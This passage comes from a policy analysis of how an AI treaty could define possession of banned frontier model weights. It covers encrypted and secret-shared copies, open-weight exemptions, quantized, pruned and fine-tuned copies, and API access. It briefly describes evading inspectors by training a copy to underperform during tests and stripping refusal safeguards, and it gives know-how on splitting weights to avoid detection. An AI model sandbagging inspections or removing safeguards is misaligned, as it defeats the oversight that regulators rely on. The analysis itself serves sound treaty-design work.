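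An agreement could avoid that kind of litigation by setting a minimum time. It might count weights as possessed only if they stay in memory for more than an hour, which would exclude routers that pass a file along. The limit would have to apply to the total time in a month, or an operator could unload the model after 59 minutes and load it again. If the agreement also prohibits running the model, its definition of possession could leave out copies in memory, since hardly anyone loads a frontier model into chip memory except to run it.

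### Encrypted copies and their keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, which is a long number, can restore it. A common standard, AES-256, uses 256-bit keys, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Someone who holds encrypted weights without the key cannot run the model or learn anything useful about it, unless a cryptographer finds a flaw in the method.

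A loose rule that ignored encrypted copies held without the key would let a government lawfully collect copies of many models and then obtain the keys through a spy, a bribe or a court order. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone. The large transfer, which takes hours and which somebody might notice, would be over long before the government breached the agreement.

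American export law has separate rules for encrypted files and the keys that decrypt them. Since 2016, a company that sends unclassified technology or software abroad, or stores it there, has not counted as exporting it if the material stays encrypted to a recognized standard from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The company also must not intentionally store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who passes on a decryption key, password or network access code, knowing that this will release controlled technology without authorization, needs the same kind of licence as for the technology itself.

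The amendments that AGORA reproduces did not change either provision, so on their face both provisions applied to model weights under control 4E091. An American developer could have kept an encrypted backup in Brazil without a licence, but it would have needed one before giving a Brazilian company the key. The ban on storage in China suggests that officials did not rely entirely on the encryption, because the country would make no difference if nobody could ever obtain the key.

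This approach is reasonable for an agreement between rivals, who would have the same worry about each other. A party could keep encrypted copies on its own territory or an ally's, but not in a country that wants the model, and handing over a key would count as handing over the weights. The approach is less suitable for a total ban, because nobody would be a lawful recipient and the only reason to keep an encrypted copy would be to use it one day.

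The one exception is an encrypted copy whose key no longer exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts destroying the key as a way to erase encrypted data. A company whose backups are locked against deletion could therefore comply on the first day by destroying the key, provided it had encrypted them. A rule that counted every encrypted copy would leave the company in breach until the locks expired. Inspectors could not easily confirm that nobody had written the key down, so they might accept this method only when the key had always been inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

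Conversely, a party may hold a key but no copy of the model. Some companies manage keys for thousands of customers without knowing what the keys open, so treating every key as a model would make these companies possessors by accident. But if neither the key nor the encrypted file counts, a developer could store the file with a friendly company abroad and keep the key at home, and nobody would possess the model. Regulators have given legal weight to such small pieces of information before. Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the export agency long held that foreigners who used a program on an American server had not received an export, provided they got no code and no software licence key.

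The agreement would close this gap if it counted anyone who has either the encrypted file or the key and can get the other. The developer in this example would then possess the model, because it can ask for its file back at any time, but the storage company would not, because it cannot demand the key. This rule adds a small part of the control definition to the custody definition, so inspectors would have to read storage contracts as well as search disks.

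### Weights divided among several holders

Frontier weights are rarely in a single file. DeepSeek published R1 as 163 separate weight files, and large storage systems split each file into fragments across many disks, so no single disk contains the model. A rule about complete copies therefore has to cover everything a party can put together, wherever the fragments are. Otherwise, nobody would count as possessing a model in ordinary cloud storage.

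A rule is harder to write when different parties hold pieces of the weights. If possession meant holding more than a certain fraction of the weights, enough partners could always divide them so that each stayed under the limit. With a limit of one tenth, for example, eleven partners could each hold an eleventh. Lowering the limit would mean that more partners were needed, but it would also cover people who hold a few useless files.

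Partners who each hold part of a model can use it without bringing the parts together. A neural network works in layers, each of which passes its results to the next, so one computer can run the first layers and send the results to another that holds the following ones. Petals, a system that researchers released in 2022, lets volunteers run models this way over the internet. One of the first was BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. Each volunteer held some of the layers, and the group could produce text without any of them needing the whole model, though the internet connections made it slower than running the model in a data centre.

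Cutting a file into pieces still gives each partner some genuine weights. A technique called secret sharing can avoid this. Suppose the eight bits of one weight are 10110100. The developer generates eight random bits, say 01100111, and compares the two strings position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 11010011. One partner takes the random string and the other takes the result. Each string alone is random and could belong to any weight, but comparing the two strings in the same way gives back 10110100. If the developer does this for the entire model, each partner has a file as large as the original that contains no information about the weights.

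The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible version in 1979. To share a secret number among three parties so that any two can recover it, the owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each party one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single party learns nothing about the secret. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but the same reasoning holds.) The owner can require any number of parties to recover the secret by using curves instead of lines. In practice, the owner would encrypt the weights once and divide only the 32-byte key among the parties.

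Developers have already distributed weights in two parts for legal reasons. In 2023, Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers under a licence that did not let them pass the weights on. The group that built Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. The file was useless alone, but anyone who had LLaMA could add the differences to its weights and get Vicuna. A lawyer could make a fair case, under the wording of control 4E091, that such a file contains only the results of subtraction and no "value learned during training".

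All these arrangements need a clause on joint possession. Under it, parties who have agreed to hold parts of a model would each possess the model if together they could restore or run it. Requiring an agreement protects someone who has downloaded half a model and has no partners. It also makes the offence harder to prove, because an inspector who finds one share sees only random-looking data and has to work out which model it belongs to and who holds the rest.

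Some governments may want to divide control of a model openly. For example, the United States and China could agree to keep an encrypted model for safety research and split the key so that neither could decrypt the model alone. A joint-possession clause would put both in breach, so the agreement would need an exception for arrangements that it sets up.

### Weights that anyone can download

Control 4E091 did not apply to open-weight models. Once a developer had published the weights, anyone could send them anywhere, and a modest amount of further training did not bring them back under control. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The benefits it cited included safety research by small groups, leading translation tools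 that small companies had built on open models, and governments' ability to examine the weights for themselves.

A second exemption applied to closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Under the legal test, officials would determine how many operations it takes to train a model that matches the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks, and any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or that number, whichever was higher. At first the number was below 10^26, so the exemption made no difference. If someone had then published the weights of a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations than that would have been exempt.

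The test had a technical flaw because C depends on who does the training. The bureau noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability out of the same number of operations. If officials took C from the open developer's own training run, a more efficient company could train a better model than the open one while staying below C, and export it freely.

Critics of a published-weights exemption object more broadly that it grows as open models improve. How fast it grows depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so open models were probably not much further behind. At that rate, the second exemption would have freed each new closed model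 from control about half a year after it was completed. The first exemption can work faster, because a developer can free its own model from control at any time by publishing it.

The bureau answered that a control on the weaker closed models would achieve nothing, because an adversary that can download a better model has no reason to steal a worse one. This reasoning is convincing for export controls, which aim to deny a rival something it does not already have, but it does not apply to an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe. A model dangerous enough to ban is still dangerous when thousands of people have it, and an exemption for published models would cover the ones that are hardest to contain.

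The opposite approach is to treat everyone who has downloaded a banned model as a possessor, as Miotti and Wasil's treaty does if read literally. This would be hard to enforce, because there may be a great many holders and nobody has a list of them. Meta announced in March 2025 that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion. That figure overstates the number of holders, since one company's servers may download the same model many times and many of the downloads were of small models, but it also omits copies that people shared privately. Scher and colleagues would instead let people keep existing models and restrict new training, which would also limit how good later open models could become.

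A ban that covers every downloader could still have some effect. Companies and universities generally obey the law, and they own most of the hardware that can run a large model at a useful speed. Websites that distribute models would take them down, so fewer people would acquire new copies. But a law that makes a great many harmless people offenders lets officials choose whom to prosecute, and governments could easily abuse it. A state accused of keeping a banned model could also correctly point out that its accuser's citizens had thousands of copies.

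An agreement could get most of the benefit without penalizing individual downloaders. It could prohibit distributing the weights and require only large holders, such as companies with enough chips to serve the model to many users, to delete them. A student with a forgotten copy of R1 would then violate the agreement only by sharing it. This would do little against a model that one person could use to cause a disaster on rented hardware. The case for covering every holder of such a model is much stronger, even if enforcement is poor.

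If an agreement exempts published weights, it has to define publication carefully. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to LLaMA, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and they spread across the internet. If a leak counts as publication, a thief can make a model legal for everyone by posting it. If a leak doesn't count, people who download the model from a public website may have no way to know it is banned. Requiring proof that they knew it was banned would protect them, and the agreement could oblige the developer to announce the leak so that later downloaders had fair warning.

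A cut-off date would stop the exemption from growing. The agreement would list the models that developers had published before a set date, and anyone could keep those. Any frontier model published later would be illegal to hold, including one from a country outside the agreement. This rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on old downloads, because violators would have to obtain a model after a well-publicized date. If negotiators announced the date in advance, developers who opposed the agreement could rush to publish their best models before it, so the date should be no later than the day the talks become public. Negotiators would also have to decide which altered versions of an exempt model the list covers, since people have published thousands of variants of the popular ones.

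## Quantized, pruned and fine-tuned copies

Many people who download an open-weight model run an altered copy, because the original is too large for their machines or does not behave as they want. An agreement that covered only exact copies would be trivial to evade, since changing a single weight makes a different file, but covering everything made from the weights would include files that can no longer do anything useful. Which altered copies an agreement should cover depends largely on how much of its ability a model keeps after each kind of change.

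### Rounding the weights

Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight. The size of the weight file follows from that number:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Quantization software works on small groups of weights and gives each group a scale factor. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.42, −0.91, 0.05 and 0.70, and each must be stored in 4 bits. A common scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7 to get a scale factor of 0.13. It then divides every weight by 0.13 and rounds the results to 3, −7, 0 and 5. The file stores these whole numbers and the scale factor. When someone runs the model, the software multiplies the whole numbers by 0.13 and gets 0.39, −0.91, 0 and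 0.65, so no weight is off by more than 0.05.

At 2 bits, the same scheme can use only −1, 0 and 1, and the scale factor becomes 0.91. The four weights become 0, −0.91, 0 and 0.91. The first has been rounded to zero, and the last has grown by almost a third. Nobody can reverse the rounding exactly, because many different weights round to the same whole number.

The scale factors take up space too. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and the software often keeps sensitive layers at higher precision, so a "4-bit" file usually averages more than 4 bits per weight. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 that averages 4.82. R1 has 671 billion weights, so the file should be about 404 billion bytes. The paper gives its size as 377 gigabytes, which matches if a gigabyte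 means 2^30 bytes instead of a billion. A treaty that limited file size in gigabytes would have to define the unit.

### Removing weights and experts

The simplest kind of pruning sets the smallest individual weights to zero. The file shrinks only if its format skips the zeros, and the model runs little faster unless the zeros fall in a regular pattern. People who want a smaller model therefore tend to remove whole blocks.

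Most of the leading open-weight models are easy to prune because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 256 experts in each of 48 layers. Its router uses only eight experts per layer at a time, but all 256 have to stay in memory. The experts account for 116 billion of the model's 122 billion weights, so deleting half the experts cuts the model from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

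To choose which experts to delete, an engineer runs the model on sample text and records what each expert contributes. A standard method called REAP scores an expert like this:

score = average of (router's weighting × size of the expert's output), over the tokens that use the expert

The engineer deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. The router then uses the next-best expert whenever it would have picked a deleted one. The model needs no retraining.

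Tseng and colleagues at Amazon found that scoring experts one at a time can underestimate the damage from deleting two that are regularly used together. Their method scores every pair of experts by how strongly the two contribute when the router picks both, then deletes the set of experts whose pair scores have the smallest total. Finding that set takes a second or two per layer.

### Further training and adapters

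The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule included a way to count training operations. The method assigns about six operations per weight to each token of training data, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections to the weights. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 37 billion × 100 million, or 2.2 × 10^19 operations. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the operations used in the original training. One H100 chip running at half speed could do that many operations in about twelve hours, although it takes several chips to hold the model.

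A small amount of training can matter a great deal. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the bureau noted that someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily.

Many people fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. In low-rank adaptation, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, the user trains a small correction to the weights and stores it in a separate file called an adapter. A typical table of weights might have 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers, and a full correction would be just as large. The adapter holds two thin tables, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000, which the software multiplies together to get the correction. Together they contain 256,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the original table. An adapter contains none of the model's own weights and does nothing by itself,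 but anyone who has the model can apply it in moments.

### How much ability a smaller copy keeps

Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduces its performance. Zhao and colleagues, at the telecoms company China Unicom, used nine benchmarks to test a 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1. Its average score was 77.78 at 16 bits and 77.65 at 8. DeepSeek published R1 itself at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version of that model is the original.

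They also tested smaller copies of R1 and of V3-0324, another DeepSeek model of the same size. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Copy | Average bits per weight | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, as published | 8 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 83.5 |
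| R1 | 4.8 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| R1 | 2.7 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 89.7 | 82.6 |
| V3-0324, as published | 8 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 89.1 | 76.7 |
| V3-0324 | 4.8 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 88.7 | 75.6 |
| V3-0324 | 2.9 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 |

At 4.8 bits, the losses are hard to tell from random variation, because the AIME has only 30 questions and scores on it varied by three to eight points between repeated attempts.

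At 2.9 bits, V3-0324 lost almost half of its AIME score but only 4 per cent of its MMLU score. Scores fell most on hard tasks, probably because errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes a 20-step problem about two times in three. At 95 per cent, it completes about one in three. Errors have less chance to build up in a multiple-choice question about a fact. The pattern has exceptions, though. The same copy fell from 89.6 to 73.6 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, but by less than five points on a similar Chinese test.

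The 2.7-bit copy of R1, made by the start-up Unsloth, did far better than the 2.9-bit copy of V3-0324. Unsloth gave more bits to the parts where rounding does most harm. These are different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect within one model. V3-0324 averaged 76.4 at about 3.6 bits with their own method, which also gives sensitive parts more bits, and 75.2 at 3.8 bits with a more uniform method.

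Smaller models seem to tolerate less rounding. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports tests on models distilled from R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion weights. Storing the weights in 4 bits was nearly lossless, but storing them in 3 bits was "risky", which the researchers defined as a loss of at least 3 per cent.

There is much less evidence on copies with fewer than 2 bits per weight. Unsloth published a copy of R1 at about 1.58 bits per weight in January 2025, which reduced the file to 131 gigabytes. The company tested it mainly by asking it to write a simple video game, which is weak evidence of how it would do on competition mathematics or laboratory science.

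General knowledge held up well under quantization but suffered most in a pruning experiment reported in *OMP-MoE* (2026). Removing half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B with REAP cut its MMLU score from 77.8 to 54.6, where guessing scores 25. Its average over eight tests fell from 68.2 to 59.1, while a different method of choosing which experts to remove kept the average at 64.3. General knowledge may have suffered most because the deleted experts held some of it. The choice of sample text may also have mattered, since the researchers used only 64 passages from Wikipedia.

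An engineer can use that choice to decide which abilities survive. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B while trying to preserve programming. Neither model had a detectable loss on the main coding test, and almost all the damage was to other abilities. The best method of choosing experts for one model did significantly worse on the other, so a method that works on one model family may fail on another. When engineers use general sample text, scores in different subjects decline together. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that about half the experts could be removed before scores dropped below the original model's, and that performance then fell more steeply.

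Tseng and colleagues found that the method of choosing which experts to remove mattered most on hard tasks. Their method beat the next best by up to 19.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, while the differences were smaller on simple factual recall. Two copies with the same share of experts removed can therefore differ widely on hard tasks.

Pruning a tiny part of a model can also wreck it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 6,000 experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from the early layers raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words its prediction is split between at each step, to 59.86. Perplexity was 8.71 when three other experts were removed from the last layer instead.

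### Four rules applied to copies of R1

Suppose an agreement bans possession of DeepSeek-R1. Drafters could extend the ban to altered copies in at least four ways. They could cover every file derived from the weights, cover a copy until it has received a set amount of further training, exempt copies below a certain size or precision, or cover copies based on a test of what they can do. The table assumes a limit on further training of one third of the original compute, a cut-off of 3 bits per weight, and a test that covers any copy with at least 90 per cent of the original's score.

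| Altered copy | Any derived file | Added training | Precision cut-off | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 bits per weight | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2.7 bits per weight | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Half the experts removed, coding preserved | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on the tests |
| Most critical experts removed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably exempt |
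| Fine-tuned to stop refusing requests | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trained further with half the original compute | Covered | A new model, judged by its total compute | Covered | Covered |

### Every file derived from the weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came close to this rule. It would have placed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so it is useful only as an example of drafting. The bill extended many of the duties to any "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy, a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, and a copy combined with other software. A developer would have had to be able to shut down every derivative it controlled and to report the theft of a derivative's weights.

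Quantized and pruned copies would normally have come under the bill's clause on changes unrelated to fine-tuning. The bill defined such changes by their effect on a model's capabilities, so a lawyer could have argued that a copy quantized with no measurable loss was neither modified nor unmodified, since its weights had changed but its capabilities had not. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by naming quantization and pruning.

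The clause on fine-tuned copies had a stranger gap. It covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this left out all fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50 and the chip runs at 40 per cent of full speed, $10 million buys about 6 × 10^24 operations, so only fine-tuning between that figure and 3 × 10^25 would have produced a derivative. The clause would not have covered a copy whose refusals someone had removed for $100. The legislators probably didn't intend this. The same cost condition appears in their definition of a new covered model, where it serves to exclude small projects. A court might still have counted the $100 copy as a derivative on the grounds that it was a copy combined with other software.

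A rule based on descent needs no benchmark scores or estimates of compute. Inspectors would have to show that one file was derived from another, which is itself a technical problem, but the holder could not argue that the copy was too weak to count. The rule also covers a weak copy that somebody might repair later.

A definition based on descent doesn't say where descent stops. A chart of the average weight in each layer is derived from the weights, and so is a file with 99 per cent of them deleted. People also merge models by averaging their weights, so after several merges the original may have contributed only a few per cent of the result. Companies also make useful small models from large ones. In 2024, NVIDIA's researchers pruned a 15-billion-weight model to 8 billion and 4 billion weights, then retrained the smaller models. If a company did this with a banned model, the small versions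 would be illegal even if they were no more capable than lawful models of the same size.

Drafters could limit the rule to files that contain a substantial part of the original weights, whether exact, rounded or adjusted by training. That would exclude charts, adapters and distilled models, which contain none of the weights. Excluding adapters would barely weaken a ban on possession, because an adapter works only for someone who has the model and is therefore already in breach. Drafters who would let people keep a model but worry about particular modifications might still want to ban distributing certain adapters.

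### A limit on added training

Fine-tuning adds to a model's total training compute. If R1 is above the compute threshold, a fine-tuned R1 is further above it, and a ban on possession covers both. California's current law on frontier developers, SB 53, also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes together with the compute used in the original training run.

A limit on added training is more useful when an agreement exempts models published before a cut-off date, because the drafters must then decide how much someone can improve an exempt model before it loses the exemption.

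Control 4E091 exempted published models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security set an allowance for training them further. In the legal text, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The bureau's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The legal figure is a quarter of the 10^26 operations at which the control began. The allowance would not transfer well to a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 operations. Someone who started with R1 could add six times the compute of its original training and still be within the allowance.

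The rule made no such allowance for closed models. For weights that developers had produced abroad with American chip technology, a note to the rule stated that the control still applied after "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The bureau explained that this was true even if a company did the later training on equipment that the rule did not cover. A copy therefore kept the original's status, whether it was a quantized copy of a controlled model or a lightly trained copy of an exempt one, and this is a sensible default for a treaty too.

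European officials chose a higher limit for a different purpose, deciding who counts as the "provider" of a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. A provider has to document the model and meet other duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for the most capable class is a third of 10^25 operations. The commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The limit comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and the commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

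A high limit does little harm there, because the original developer's duties continue and the limit mainly determines who has to document the change. An agreement that used the same fraction to protect exempt models would be very permissive. For R1, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 60,000 times what it takes to fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens. MIRI's ceiling of 10^23 operations for post-training is much stricter.

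Even a strict limit measures the training compute spent on changing a model, not how much the change affects what the model does. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, and quantization and pruning need none. The measured compute also can never fall. If an owner deleted all but one expert in each layer of R1, the badly damaged model would still count as one trained with 4 × 10^24 operations.

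### A size or precision cut-off

An inspector can check a file's size and bits per weight in minutes, without running the model. Drafters might therefore exempt copies below 3 bits per weight, or below 100 gigabytes, on the theory that a model reduced that much is no longer dangerous.

The measurements do not support a fixed size cut-off. At 2.7 bits, R1 scored within a point of the original on average, while the ruined copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was almost full size. File size also varies for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights already at about 4.25 bits, so the full model is just over 60 gigabytes. A limit of 100 gigabytes would exempt the undamaged original, although it took slightly more compute to train than R1.

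A limit relative to the original's size would solve that problem but not the broader one. Engineers can combine pruning and quantization. Qwen3.5-122B with half its experts removed and the rest stored at 4 bits per weight would take up about 31 gigabytes, an eighth of its original size. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes experiments that kept as few as 64 of R1's 256 experts in each layer, leaving roughly 180 billion weights.

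A fixed limit would also encourage people who wanted to keep a banned model to look for the best compressed copy that fell just under it, and compression methods keep improving. Developers could even train models below the limit from the start. Microsoft researchers have trained small models in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, about 1.58 bits each, so those models lost nothing to rounding after training.

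### Testing the copy

A capability test comes closest to what governments worry about. If a copy can no longer do anything dangerous, there is little reason to ban it, however it was made.

Whether a copy counts depends heavily on the choice of tests. V3-0324 at 2.9 bits kept 96 per cent of its MMLU score and 54 per cent of its AIME score, so a limit of 90 per cent would cover it under MMLU but exempt it under AIME. Pruning makes the choice matter even more. Jha preserved programming at the expense of other abilities, and a government could try to preserve weapons design in the same way, then show inspectors a model that failed general-knowledge exams. The tests would have to measure the dangerous abilities directly, so inspectors would need to agree on what those are and keep the questions secret.

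Chance would decide some close cases. Zhao and colleagues found that an earlier version of V3 scored 41.7 on the AIME at 4.8 bits and 38.3 at full precision, though rounding surely did not improve the model. A longer test would help, but it would cost more to run on each of the thousands of variants in circulation. A holder could also train a copy to answer badly during the inspection and undo the training afterwards.

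The more serious problem is that a government could pass inspection with a weakened copy, then repair it with further training after the inspectors left. NVIDIA's researchers needed up to 40 times less training data to rebuild their pruned models than to train models of the same size from scratch. Holders can train a quantized copy too. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte chip by keeping its weights at 4 bits and training an adapter on top.

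Inspectors could allow for this by trying to repair the copy before they test it. A natural compute budget would be 10^22 operations, the amount of post-training that MIRI's draft leaves free of oversight. A hundred H100 chips at half speed would take a little over two days to perform them. If the copy still failed the tests, its holder probably could not restore it by lawful training alone. A more skilled team might succeed where the inspectors failed, so the inspectors should set the passing score well below the level that worries them.

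Testing every copy would be too expensive, but testing a few would be manageable. An agreement could presume that any file with a substantial part of a banned model's weights is covered, and let a holder apply for an exemption and pay for the tests. The EU already places a similar burden of proof on companies. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, and the provider may submit benchmark results to show otherwise. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, and a treaty should not either, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

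Most individuals would never apply, so a student with a badly degraded copy of R1 would still be in breach unless the agreement exempted small holders. The presumption works better for companies. A phone maker that wanted to ship a small model derived from a banned one could afford the tests, or avoid the question by training a model of the same size from scratch.

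## Access through an API

Quantizing and pruning matter only to someone who has a model's weights. An API customer doesn't have them, but would still possess the model under the access definition because it can obtain outputs on request. Whether an agreement adopts that definition affects far more people than any rule about altered files, because more than a billion people use AI, most of them through models that run on someone else's machines.

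### What a customer gets

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of the likely ones. Most customers receive only the chosen tokens. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which developers use to judge how confident the model is. Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer, but providers often show customers only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training on the full reasoning.

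Some providers also fine-tune a model for a customer. The customer uploads examples, and the provider uses them to train a version with altered weights on its own machines. The customer can then send requests to that version but never receives its weights.

An API customer cannot copy the model, run it offline, or keep using it after the provider closes the account. The customer also cannot delete the provider's safeguards, although some people find prompts that get around them, and fine-tuning can weaken them unless the provider checks the training examples. Closing the account stops future requests, but the customer keeps every output it has already received.

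Outputs also reveal some information about the weights. In 2024, researchers recovered a small part of some commercial models through their APIs, and providers changed the APIs in response. Nobody has publicly recovered a whole frontier model this way. Anyone who did would have the weights, so the custody definition would cover them without a rule on access.

### From a chat window to a government installation

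The table lists six kinds of access, starting with the most limited, and shows whether the customer needs the provider's consent in each. A customer who needs consent lacks control.

| Kind of access | What the customer gets | Who can stop it | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Answers to typed questions | The provider, at any time | No |
| Standard API | Automated requests in large numbers | The provider, at any time | No |
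| API with token probabilities | Some of the model's confidence in each word | The provider, at any time | No |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | A version adapted to the customer's data | The provider, at any time | No |
| Reserved capacity on a long contract | A guaranteed share of chips for a fixed term | The provider in practice, even if the contract forbids it | Only if a legal right is enough |
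| Dedicated government installation | The model on an isolated network | The provider, if the machines still depend on it | Often |

The provider's consent is a weaker check than the American veto over NATO's missiles would have been. Software screens requests, without a person considering each one, and lets most of them through. The company in effect consents in advance but can withdraw its consent later.

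A customer with reserved capacity might have a contract that does not let the provider refuse lawful requests. The customer then has a right to run the model without further consent, but the provider can still breach the contract by switching it off, and risk a lawsuit. A treaty that copied the 1966 American phrase "right or ability" would make this customer a possessor, because either is enough. Dropping the word "right" would avoid that and lose little, since a contractual right does not enable the customer to run the model once the provider has switched it off.

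Government installations vary more. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network for American intelligence agencies that has no connection to the public internet. In such cases, inspectors could ask whether the government could still use the model a month after the provider withdrew its consent. If the government's staff could keep it running, the government has control, even if its analysts reach the model through an ordinary API. If the weights are on the government's disks, the government also has custody.

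A state could also order a provider on its territory to answer its requests, so on a broad reading of "ability", every government controls every model that its companies serve. Drafters could avoid this by counting a state as possessing a model only if it can run the model without the provider's cooperation, and by treating a state that seizes the machines as acquiring the model at that point.

### The case against counting access

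A possession ban normally requires the possessor to give something up, but an API customer has nothing to delete or surrender and can use the model only as long as the provider allows. If API access counted as possession, drafters would also have to exempt nearly everyone who uses a chat app.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control where companies stored model weights and built large clusters of chips. It explained that people around the world could keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It also cited good service to foreign customers as a reason American developers might need to store models abroad. But the bureau wanted American companies to stay ahead, so it had a commercial motive for keeping APIs open that treaty drafters may not share.

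Counting access as possession would also add little under a total ban. A provider that serves a banned model holds the weights and runs them, so it breaches the treaty under both the custody and operation definitions. Once it stops, its customers lose access whether or not the treaty covers them.

Access matters more when the provider is acting lawfully or is beyond the agreement's reach. An agreement might license a few companies to hold frontier models and deny those models to certain states. Or a company in a country outside the agreement might sell access to customers in member states. A member state's army could then use a banned model while its government truthfully reported that it held no copy. Miotti and Wasil's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* would probably cover that army, because it bans use as well as possession. A ban on use addresses the problem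 more directly than broadening the definition of possession to include access.

### What a state can gain by querying

Supporters of counting API access as possession argue that a state can gain most of a model's military or research value without holding the weights. The evidence on military value is mixed. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers in the People's Liberation Army's Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive military source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely within military networks. The unit evidently found GPT-3.5's outputs useful but still wanted a model it could run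 itself.

An API is a poor tool for secret work because the provider can read what the customer sends. A weapons laboratory that used a foreign model would be describing its programme to a company that might tell its own government. A state would also probably lose the service during a war, when it would need it most.

Customers can still do a good deal of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people using Claude models for hacking, surveillance of dissidents and work on conventional weapons between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found these customers and disrupted their operations, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copies. The report covers only the cases Anthropic noticed, so it does not show how much misuse the company missed.

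The argument is stronger for research, and strongest for research on AI. Much of that work is not secret, and its results last after the service ends. If a state spends a year using a foreign model to design its own, it keeps the new model even if the provider then cuts off access. MIRI's concern about models that can substantially automate AI development therefore applies to a customer of such a model as well as to its holder, although a provider that recognizes the work can refuse it.

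### How outputs train a second model

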